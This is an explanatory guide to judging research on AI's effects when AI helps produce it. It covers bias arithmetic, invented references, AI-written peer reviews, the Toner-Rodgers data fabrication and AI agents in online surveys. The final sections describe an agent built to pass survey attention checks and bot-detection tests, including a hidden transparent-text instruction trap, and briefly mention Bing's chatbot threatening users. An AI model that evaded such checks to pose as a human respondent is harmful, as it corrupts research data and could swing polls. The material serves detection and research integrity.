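# Can research on AI's effects be trusted when AI helps produce it?

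## What counts as evidence on AI's effects, and where AI enters its production

Research on the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) examines what changes when people use AI systems at work, in education and elsewhere, and how safely those systems behave. Typical questions are whether programmers finish tasks sooner with AI help, whether pupils learn more from an AI tutor, and whether a system will help someone build a weapon. Most of this research now concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write, classify and reason in language.

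Researchers also use LLMs to draft papers, label interview answers, mark exam scripts, run statistics or review manuscripts. A study of AI's effect on learning can therefore depend on an AI model's estimate of how much the pupils learned. Using a model this way is not a fault in itself, because human markers also make mistakes and a model may make fewer. But readers need to know whether the model's mistakes could have changed the result, in which direction and by how much.

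### Kinds of evidence

Randomised trials give the most direct evidence that AI caused a change. Chance decides who gets the AI tool, so at the start the groups differ only by luck. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which classes would immediately adopt AI tools designed by their own instructors and which would wait a term. Exam scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation in the classes that got the tools.

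In observational studies, researchers compare people who chose to use AI with people who used it less or not at all. A trial can also contain such a comparison. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) tested Medly, an AI tutoring platform, on pupils preparing for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Among pupils with access to Medly, each extra question answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. Harrison and colleagues declined to call this an effect, because motivated pupils may answer more questions and score higher anyway.

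Surveys and self-reports record what people believe AI did for them. In the trial by Li and colleagues, 16 times as many students said the AI aids improved the course as said the aids made it worse. But only 2,019 of 4,898 students answered, and the universities' ordinary course evaluations showed no detectable effect on satisfaction.

Exposure estimates predict how many of a job's duties AI could do or speed up. A person or a model rates the duties of a payroll clerk, for example, without observing any clerk use AI. Usage logs record real sessions, but they seldom show what would have happened without AI, so analysts have to estimate it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used transcripts of coding sessions to calculate a "time savings factor", which is the estimated time for a task without AI divided by the estimated time with it.

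A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Most pooling methods are variations on a weighted average, in which more precise studies usually count for more, according to *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook of the medical-evidence network Cochrane.

Safety tests measure the AI system instead of its users. Testers give the system tasks, such as a request for dangerous instructions, and score its responses. The scores can be hard to interpret. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review of tests meant to measure harmlessness, many of which mostly tracked a model's general capability.

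### An imaginary trial of an AI tutor

Suppose a university team tests an AI maths tutor on 600 fifteen-year-olds. Half use the tutor for a term while the other half revise as usual. All of them then sit a test with written answers.

Before a trial of an AI tutor begins, researchers may use a model to search the earlier literature, suggest a sample size and draft the test questions. If the same model also runs the tutor, the test questions may resemble the ones pupils practised with it. Humans may also do part of the tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils, run by Google's LearnLM team and the company Eedi, in which human tutors supervised every message and approved 76.4% of the model's drafts with at most a tiny edit. The trial tested the model under supervision, so a school that used it without supervision might see different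 results.

During the term the pupils fill in questionnaires about effort and confidence, and some paste the questions into a chatbot. A model may then mark their tests, as in the trial by Harrison and colleagues, where class teachers checked the marks and could change them. A model may also label free text. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to sort 1,414 student comments by theme, then compared its labels with a researcher's on 200 of them and found 95.9% agreement. Their main finding came from supervised exams, so it did not depend on those labels.

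The next stage is statistical analysis, where an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps of work on its own) can clean the data, decide which pupils to exclude and fit the regression. Exclusions matter even when people make them openly and for good reason. Li and colleagues, for example, dropped ten class-terms (one class in one term) from the learning analysis because students could have used AI in the assessments, a rule they had not registered in advance. An agent could try dozens of such rules in minutes and report the one that gives the most attractive result.

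The team may then have a model write the paper and supply references, as many researchers now do. A reviewer may ask another model for an opinion on the manuscript. Later, a different team may use a model to find the published trial, copy its result and add it to a meta-analysis.

### The numbers a study reports

An effect size states how much an outcome differs between groups. Since tests have different scales, researchers often convert the difference into a standardised mean difference (SMD):

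SMD = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Cochrane uses a version of the standardized mean difference called Hedges' g, which uses the standard deviation pooled across both groups.

In the Medly trial, pupils with the tutor averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the others 11.39, after adjustment for earlier scores. The 2.56-mark gap gives a g of 0.33, so one standard deviation was about 7.8 marks, and an SMD of 0.1 on this test is a little under one mark. The conversion differs between tests. Physics and biology pupils both gained 2.93 marks, but g was 0.31 in physics and 0.52 in biology because the biology marks were less spread out.

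A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray by chance if researchers repeated the study. Li and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.32 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.13. Their 95% confidence interval, 0.06 to 0.59, extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many participants. When a study randomly assigns whole classes, as this one did, the standard error depends more on the number of classes than on the number of students. In a meta-analysis, a model that records the standard error of a group's average as the standard deviation will exaggerate the effect. With 100 pupils in each group, that standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the effect comes out ten times too large.

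Publication bias is the tendency for positive or significant results to be published more often than null ones. Cochrane's tool for judging this risk covers both whole studies and single results that go missing because of their size, direction or statistical significance. Safety evidence can also go missing. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

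Heterogeneity is real variation in effects between studies, beyond what chance would produce. A tutor may work well in one school and do nothing in another. A confidence interval around a pooled average does not show this spread. A prediction interval does: it gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. Deeks and colleagues give a simple formula:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

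Here M is the pooled average, SE its standard error, τ (tau) the standard deviation of true effects between studies, and t a multiplier close to 2 unless there are few studies. Take 20 imaginary tutor trials with an average effect of 0.40, a standard error of 0.08 and a τ of 0.30. The confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.57, so the average effect appears clearly positive. The prediction interval runs from −0.25 to 1.05, so a school that adopts a similar tutor could plausibly see its pupils do worse.

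### Random error, systematic bias, shared error and fabrication

Random error comes from chance differences, such as which pupils were assigned to which group or who slept badly before the test. It raises some studies' estimates and lowers others', so it tends to cancel out when researchers pool the results.

Systematic bias pushes a study's result in one direction, so, as Cochrane explains, repeating a biased study many times still gives the wrong answer on average. METR (2026) found this problem in its follow-up to an earlier trial, in which experienced programmers had taken 19% longer with AI. Programmers proposed their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each. By late 2025, 30% to 50% of them said they were holding back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. For programmers who had also been in the earlier trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated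 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Recruiting ten times as many programmers who held back tasks in the same way would have narrowed the interval without removing the bias.

Biases that differ from study to study can partly offset one another in a meta-analysis. Deeks and colleagues warn that the average is right only if overestimates and underestimates balance, which they consider unlikely. They can't balance if the studies all have the same bias, and AI makes this kind of shared error easy to produce. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a researcher who picks a model to label data also picks that model's pattern of mistakes. If 100 teams pick the same model, they all get the same pattern.

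Suppose the tutor's true effect is 0.20 standard deviations, each trial has a standard error of 0.15, and the marking model's taste in prose adds 0.10 to the effect in every trial. Pooling then gives, on average:

| Trials pooled | Pooled effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.01 to 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
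| 100 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

The random error shrinks by a factor of ten, while the shared error stays at 0.10. The interval from a single trial is wide enough to include the true value, but with 25 or more trials the interval excludes it.

Fabrication means a result, record or reference with no real basis, whether a person invented it or a model generated it and nobody checked. A fabricated effect size need not bear any relation to the true effect. Pooling it with other studies does not reliably dilute it, because each study is usually weighted by one over its standard error squared. An invented trial with a standard error of 0.05 gets nine times the weight of a real one with 0.15.

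### Three meanings of "contamination"

Writers on AI research use "contamination" for three unrelated problems. One is AI-generated material in the scientific literature, such as whole papers and references to works that do not exist. This material affects what readers and meta-analysts find when they search for evidence.

Control-group contamination occurs when people in a trial who were meant to work or study without AI use it anyway. It usually makes AI look less effective than it is. If a tutor raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations and 40% of the control pupils get the same benefit from a chatbot at home, the trial will show a gain of about 0.18. Whether this is an error depends on the research question. Harrison and colleagues let control pupils revise with anything except Medly, including other digital platforms, because they wanted to know what Medly added to ordinary revision.

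In safety and capability testing, contamination means that test questions were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce memorized answers, and its score overstates what it can do with new questions.

### Could the AI's errors depend on the answer?

One test separates harmless uses of AI from the ones that can change a finding: could the AI's errors depend on the answer to the question being asked? For a trial with two groups, the reason is simple arithmetic:

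measured difference = true difference + (average error in the AI group − average error in the control group)

If a marking model gives every pupil one mark too many, the error cancels out when the groups are compared. But the model could give higher marks to the tidy, signposted prose that other LLMs produce, a style pupils may have picked up from the tutor. If only those pupils get the extra mark, the measured effect in a trial like Medly's grows by 0.13 standard deviations, well over a third of the 0.33 reported. A teacher who checks the marks removes the error only by catching it, which is harder if the teacher knows which pupils had the tutor.

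*Benchmark Illusion* states the general condition that when a model labels a study's outcome, its labelling errors must be unrelated to the factors under study, the true outcome and any hidden influence on both. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that this condition is easily violated, with prestige cues alone moving a model's ratings by 12 to 13 points. Such errors can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) sorts the possible mistakes in a study's findings into four types: finding an effect that does not exist, missing a real one, getting an effect's sign wrong and getting its size wrong.

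Labelling errors can bias results even when more than 90% of labels are right, according to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026). Suppose a model sorts 1,000 essays into AI-written and not, with 95% accuracy on both kinds, and 100 of them are AI-written. It flags 95 of those and 45 of the others, so about a third of the flagged essays are false alarms. If these errors are unrelated to grades, any difference in grades between pupils who submitted AI-written essays and those who didn't will look about a third smaller than it is. Such errors still bias the result, but in a known direction.

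Polishing grammar is one of the safer uses of AI in research. A model that corrects the English of a finished paper cannot alter the exam scores the paper is based on. It might change "may improve" to "improves", but a reader who relies on the reported numbers can discount that change.

At the other end, a model estimates how much time AI saves. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, estimate how long people would have needed to do tasks without AI that they had done with Claude's help, then calculated the savings from those estimates. Suppose a task took 30 minutes with AI and would have taken 60 without it. If the model guesses 90, the time savings factor rises from 2 to 3 and the minutes saved double from 30 to 60. The model's error goes directly into the result, and nothing cancels it. Anthropic did compare Claude's estimates with human estimates and tracked times for a set of software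 tasks, and found the accuracy promising. That is the right kind of check, but it covers only software work, so it doesn't show how well Claude estimates the time a lawyer or a teacher would need.

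## Checking a paper's text, references and peer review

### How common AI-assisted writing is

A reader who suspects that a model helped write a recent paper will usually be right. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of papers from December 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, show signs of AI-assisted writing or editing, up from 19% in 2023.

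The estimate comes from word frequencies across about 1.2 million papers and doesn't classify individual papers. Holzwarth and colleagues started with 379 marker words, including "delves", "potential" and "these", that became much more common in abstracts after ChatGPT's release. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025. The line predicts how many papers would contain the word if nobody wrote with a language model. It predicted that 33% of abstracts would contain "these" in December 2025, but 50% did.

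Several earlier studies used the gap between such figures, here 17 points, as their measure of AI use. The gap is too small, because some authors would have used the word anyway and some AI-assisted papers do not contain it. The full relation is:

AI-assisted share = (observed frequency − expected frequency) / (frequency in AI-assisted papers − expected frequency)

Nobody knows which papers are AI-assisted, so the frequency of a given word in them is also unknown. Holzwarth and colleagues avoid this problem by counting papers that contain at least one word from a large set, as nearly all AI-assisted papers do. If 60% of papers are AI-assisted, and 80% of human-written papers and all AI-assisted ones contain at least one of the words, then 92% of all papers do. That is 12 percentage points above the rate for human-written papers. If every paper were AI-assisted, the difference would be 20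 points. Dividing 12 by 20 gives the correct share, 60%.

This explains most of the disagreement with older figures. Studies that relied on gaps put AI-assisted writing at 12% to 16% of papers in 2024, while Holzwarth and colleagues put it at 52%. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) counted how many more papers contained certain marker words than past growth would predict, and concluded that models had helped with more than 10% of the papers published in 2024. That figure was a minimum, so the 52% estimate does not contradict it.

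The weak point of the new method is the expected frequency. If people's own use of the words in the example had risen from 80% to 84%, the same data would imply an AI-assisted share of 50% instead of 60%. People may be picking up chatbots' vocabulary or avoiding it, and nobody knows which tendency is stronger. Surveys offer some reassurance about the estimate. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing.

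The estimate counts any use, from one reworded sentence to a whole draft, and much of that use is probably help with English. In 2025 the share was 72% for papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% for the others. In passages of equal length, signs of AI were about twice as common in discussion sections (68%) as in methods sections (32%). None of this is a reason to doubt a finding, because AI use is so common that it barely helps distinguish good papers from bad ones.

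Polished prose is no longer a reason for trust either. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, showed the same pattern.

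Researchers who took up LLMs also posted more papers to online repositories. Their output rose by 36% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences and law). Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this increase. They dated each author's adoption from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted, and such an abstract is more likely to appear when an author is already posting more papers. Their data also end in June 2024, before much stronger models arrived. Still, reviewers now face more manuscripts and can learn less from how well each one is written.

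### Invented references

Models that draft text sometimes cite references that do not exist. Such references have also appeared in court filings and government reports, but they are easier to check for in scientific papers because databases list most of the scientific literature.

The largest audit covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched two scholarly databases for each title and tried Google Scholar for those still missing. Real references sometimes fail such a search too, because of typing errors or obscure journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before LLMs. They used a model to weed out non-academic sources, but if its error rate stayed constant over time, the subtraction removes it. For August 2025 they estimate:

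| Repository | Invented references, share of all references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN had by far the highest rate, nearly one reference in 50. Many economists post working papers there, including papers on AI and productivity, so the problem affects work that forecasters and policymakers often read before peer review. Most affected papers contain only a few such references. On SSRN, the share of papers in which some references, but no more than 10%, were unmatched rose by 7.4 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 2.0 points.

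A second audit, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central against the records their identifiers led to and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. The automated checker had a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it called fabricated was not.

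Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in a single month is twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Much of the difference probably arises because invented references often lack a working identifier, and Topaz's team verified only 97.1 million of the 126 million references it began with. Its figure of one paper in 277 is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Zhao and colleagues' figures could be too high if something besides AI has made references harder to match since 2022.

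Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report that *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checking, screened over 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists then examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, or about one in 60 of all the publications screened, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the suspicious references were real, so a software flag alone does not prove that a reference is fabricated.

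An invented reference shows that nobody checked that entry against its source. Other carelessness in the paper is also more likely, since invented references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. But an invented reference does not show that the data are false. Naddaf and Quill describe a dentistry paper that cited a garbled version of a real preprint after ChatGPT had suggested it. The journal corrected the entry, and a co-author said the conclusions did not depend on it.

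How much an invented reference matters depends on what it is used for. If the imaginary trial of an AI maths tutor cites a non-existent paper on the popularity of chatbots, the exam scores are unaffected, but if it cites one as proof that its test measures mathematical skill, the main outcome loses its support. In a review article or meta-analysis, the references can be the data, and the ethicists Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik argue that inventing a reference used in this way amounts to data fabrication. The *Lancet* audit found a fabrication rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

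In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), two former editors of medical journals call for retracting any paper with an invented reference. Topaz would retract a paper only when its conclusions depend on the invented reference. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two invented references. Topaz's rule is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a result is right, though the stricter rule might make authors more careful. When the audit ended, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

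Hosseini considers invented references a smaller problem than real references that don't support the claim, because the latter are much harder to catch. The choice of real references can also be biased. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references favour prominent authors even in their real references. But Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM users in general cited slightly less famous work than before. The two results may be compatible, since authors who let an invented reference through are probably those who accept a model's suggestions most readily.

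### AI-written reviews and the limits of detection

Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85% of the unmatched references remained. Reviewers may not have checked the references, and some reviewers now have models write their reviews.

In November 2025 Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, screened the submissions to ICLR 2026 and their reviews after a researcher publicly asked for help with suspicious reviews. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the screening covered 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that the company classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-written and found some AI involvement in over half. ICLR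 allowed reviewers to use a model for spelling and grammar, but a fully AI-written review could break its code of ethics. Emi's post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt the kind of detection software Pangram sells.

Pangram tested its software on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. The software labelled none of them as fully AI-written and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI. In an independent test, reported in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), it flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. Even at that rate, it would wrongly flag only about 15 of 75,800 reviews, so false alarms cannot explain the 21%.

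The stronger objection is that the software can label a review as AI-written when a person wrote it and a model only polished it. The 2022 reviews include no polished ones, so Pangram's control could not measure how often this happens. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives examples of this mistake in which the polished reviews kept the human's points and structure. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts after light AI editing. If 10% of ICLR reviewers wrote their own reviews and had a model polish them, and the software labelled half of these reviews as fully AI-written, five of the 21 percentage points would be wrong.

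Detectors also miss some AI text, which pushes the 21% estimate down. In the independent test, the share of AI-rewritten abstracts that Pangram classified as human varied by the model that rewrote them, reaching four in five for Muse-Glimmer. More than 96% of AI rewrites escaped detection after being run through tools that disguise AI text. The 21% estimate is a reasonable sign that AI-written reviews are common, but its margin of error is much wider than Pangram's published error rates suggest.

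A separate study, *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026), supports the general scale. Shen and Wang trained a detector on reviews from 2021. In samples from 2025, it classed 20% of ICLR reviews and 12% of reviews from the journal *Nature Communications* as AI-generated. It flagged almost none in samples from 2022 and 2023. But all the AI-written training examples came from a single model, and the detector has only two labels, with no category for human-written reviews polished by AI.

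A detector accurate enough to estimate how much text is AI-written can still be unfair to individuals. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, criticised Pangram's chief executive for publicly accusing named journalists, and described a columnist who got different results when he rechecked the same articles. Requarth later conceded that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-written text from major models, but still doubts its published error rates in ordinary use. The post also cites a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a student who submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work has a 5% to 10% chance of a false accusation if a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000.

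The International Conference on Machine Learning rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken rules on LLM use that they had accepted, according to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). A reader judging a study doesn't need to accuse anyone, and running its text through a detector adds little. A positive result would only confirm that AI helped write the text, which is true of most papers, and would not show whether AI affected the data.

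### How AI reviewers score papers

AI-assisted reviewers are more generous, mainly to weak papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three AI conferences. At ICLR, where ratings run from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Those figures are weak evidence of favouritism towards AI text, because when the study compared reviews of the same paper, the increases were 0.24 and 0.34 points, a difference that chance could explain. AI-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, and AI-assisted reviewers rated the weakest submissions 0.4 to 0.5 points higher whether they were AI-assisted or human-written. For good papers, the increase was close to zero.

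The effect was larger when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the reviews alone. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. Newer models are better at telling strong papers from weak ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three of them with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but only the human ratings separated the papers chosen for talks from those accepted as posters.

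The wording of AI reviews also varies by model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by humans.

One experiment, *LLM-REVal* (2025), does suggest that AI reviewers favour LLM-written papers. They gave these papers higher scores than matched human-written ones, but human judges who did not know the authorship preferred the human paper in 57% of comparisons and the LLM paper in 33%. The judges saw only the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in favour of the LLM paper, so they probably disagreed with the AI reviewers more than they would have on typical pairs.

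There is less evidence on whether AI reviewers miss serious flaws. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's points by 31% for *Nature* journals and 39% for ICLR, about as much as two human reviewers overlap with each other. This overlap does not show how many real errors the model or the human reviewers missed.

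Models can also comment on reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which about half of 44,831 reviews were assigned to receive private AI feedback on vague, mistaken or rude comments. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, but these cases all came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Papers in the feedback group were accepted 32.3% of the time and the others 30.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

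Only some of the trial's results depend on a model's judgement. Thakkar and colleagues detected revisions by comparing the text of reviews before and after the feedback, so AI errors could not affect the 26.6% figure. But to count the suggestions that reviewers adopted (12,222), they relied on the same model that had written the feedback. The feedback made reviews clearer, but the trial did not test whether it helped reviewers find more errors in the papers.

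### Three checks for a reader

1. Check the references that carry the argument. These are the ones that supply a number, justify a measurement or support the central claim. Follow the identifier, search for the exact title and, if both fail, look in the journal's own archive. Then open the source and find the passage, because a real paper may not contain the claim. A random sample is a poor substitute: if one reference in 50 is invented, checking five at random finds it only a tenth of the time. Failure to find a title is weaker evidence when the source is a regional journal in another language.

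2. Read the AI-use statement. A useful one names the model and the task. "We used an LLM to improve the English" raises few questions, while "we used an LLM to code the interviews" makes the accuracy of those codes part of the result. A missing statement reveals almost nothing. Gray cites a count of fewer than 500 papers in 2023 that acknowledged using such tools, although surveys that year suggested that a quarter or more of researchers had used them for manuscripts. Many journals do not require authors to disclose copyediting.

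3. Look for open reviews. ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and some journals publish theirs. A specific criticism, such as a missing control group, is worth following up whoever or whatever wrote it, because a reader can compare it with the paper and the authors' reply. General praise and a middling score count for less, since AI-assisted reviews give both too easily to weak papers. Preprints on SSRN may have had no review at all, and in that case the reader has to do the reviewers' work.

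## Checking that the data are real and the comparison is fair

Even a paper with accurate references and enthusiastic readers can report data that nobody can trace. The best-known case in research on AI's effects came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted a paper that looked like the best evidence yet that AI speeds up science. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American firm that had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for inventing materials, at randomly assigned times. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, patent filings rose by 39%, and product innovation rose by 17%. The output of the best researchers nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little.

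Two of MIT's leading economists, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, praised the paper. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, published in *The Wall Street Journal*, that testimony to Congress cited it in November 2024. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* says that the Congressional Research Service referred to it in March 2025 and the European Central Bank in April. By then, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had written to Autor and Acemoglu with doubts on 5 January, and they had taken the case to MIT's discipline committee in February, but the doubts were not yet public.

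On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings. The student had left MIT.

MIT kept the details of its review confidential, so exactly what happened is not publicly known. Dugan and Lahart conclude that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study, but he told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. Corning and 3M, two of the few American companies that could fit the paper's description, told the *Journal* that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. Corning had also complained to a United Nations agency about a web domain that combined its name with the word "research". The agency found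 that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.

Nothing on the public record shows that an AI model made up the data. The paper did report using Claude 3.5 to classify the scientists' tasks, as a materials scientist noted in the blog post *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* on the day of MIT's statement. A reader who looked only for AI use would have asked how accurate that classification was, but even perfect accuracy would not have made the findings valid if the classified records did not exist.

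The blog post lists warning signs that a reader could have seen in the paper. Very few American firms employ a thousand scientists to discover materials, and hardly any spread them so evenly across metals, polymers and biomaterials. Such a firm would also have had to run an elaborate trial on its own staff, then give the results to a beginning doctoral student instead of publishing them. The paper compared crystal structures using a method that is hard even for specialists, and did not explain how one score could cover both alloys and polymers. Almost every outcome improved, with tiny p-values.

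A study that finds every effect it tests for is suspicious because genuine studies miss some real effects by chance. A study with an 80% chance of detecting each of ten independent effects would detect all ten only about one time in nine. But a large sample raises those odds, and outcomes in one firm tend to rise together, so clean results are only a reason to ask questions.

Changes between drafts are harder to explain away. Dugan and Lahart found that the number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 by September. The share of idea generation done by AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. An author can have a good reason to redefine a sample, but the paper should state it.

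The quickest check for most readers is to ask who besides the author can confirm that the data exist. This could be a named company, a public archive or a co-author who has handled the raw files. Many honest studies use confidential records from an unnamed firm, and in those cases a supervisor or journal editor can confirm the arrangement. They should look up the firm's contact details themselves, because anyone who controls a domain like the one Corning complained about could send emails that seem to come from the company. If nobody independent can vouch for the data, forecasters should give the result no weight, however well it fits with other evidence.

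### AI-written answers in online surveys

Researchers can also collect data honestly and still not know whether people or AI produced the answers. Many studies of how people use AI recruit through online platforms that pay a dollar or two per questionnaire. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three ways AI can be involved in answering these surveys. A person may use a model to help with the written answers, or give an AI agent the link and let it fill in everything. An agent may also hold an account on the platform and take surveys with no person involved, which is much harder to arrange. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, add that AI can affect responses indirectly. People who write every word themselves may have picked up chatbots' phrasing, or may behave differently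 because they suspect that their partner in an experiment is a bot.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to test whether the usual defences of online surveys still work. The agent received a random age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers and typed one key at a time, with typos. It failed ten of 6,000 attempts at attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless respondents. It also declined about 98% of the tasks meant to expose an AI by asking for something few people can do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. In a replication of a known political experiment, it correctly guessed the study's purpose in 85% to 96% of trials.

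Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers from agents told to favour one candidate would have changed who was ahead in each of seven close national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

All this shows what an agent can do once it is inside a survey. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood never showed an agent getting past the identity checks and account histories that the better platforms use. They have a stake in this, since one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it. The journal that published Westwood's study also rejected their letter. But they are right that a demonstration can't establish how common answers from agents are.

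Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured it. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents, then kept the five tests that people rarely failed and ordinary agents often did. One looks for typing that is too fast or too even. Another hides an instruction in transparent text, which a machine reads and a person doesn't see. They counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as possible AI:

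| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

The in-person row matters most for interpreting the others, because real people sometimes fail these tests. The Prolific failure rate does not clearly differ from the in-person rate. Without the in-person baseline, Zhang and colleagues might also have kept tests that more than 16% of real people failed, and reported those failures as AI.

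The tests caught every agent that worked without human help and whose designers had not seen the tests. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests evaded them every time, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. That expense deters people who take surveys for income, but it would not deter someone who wanted to swing a poll. They could submit 52 fake answers for about $324, though they would also have to get the accounts and be sampled.

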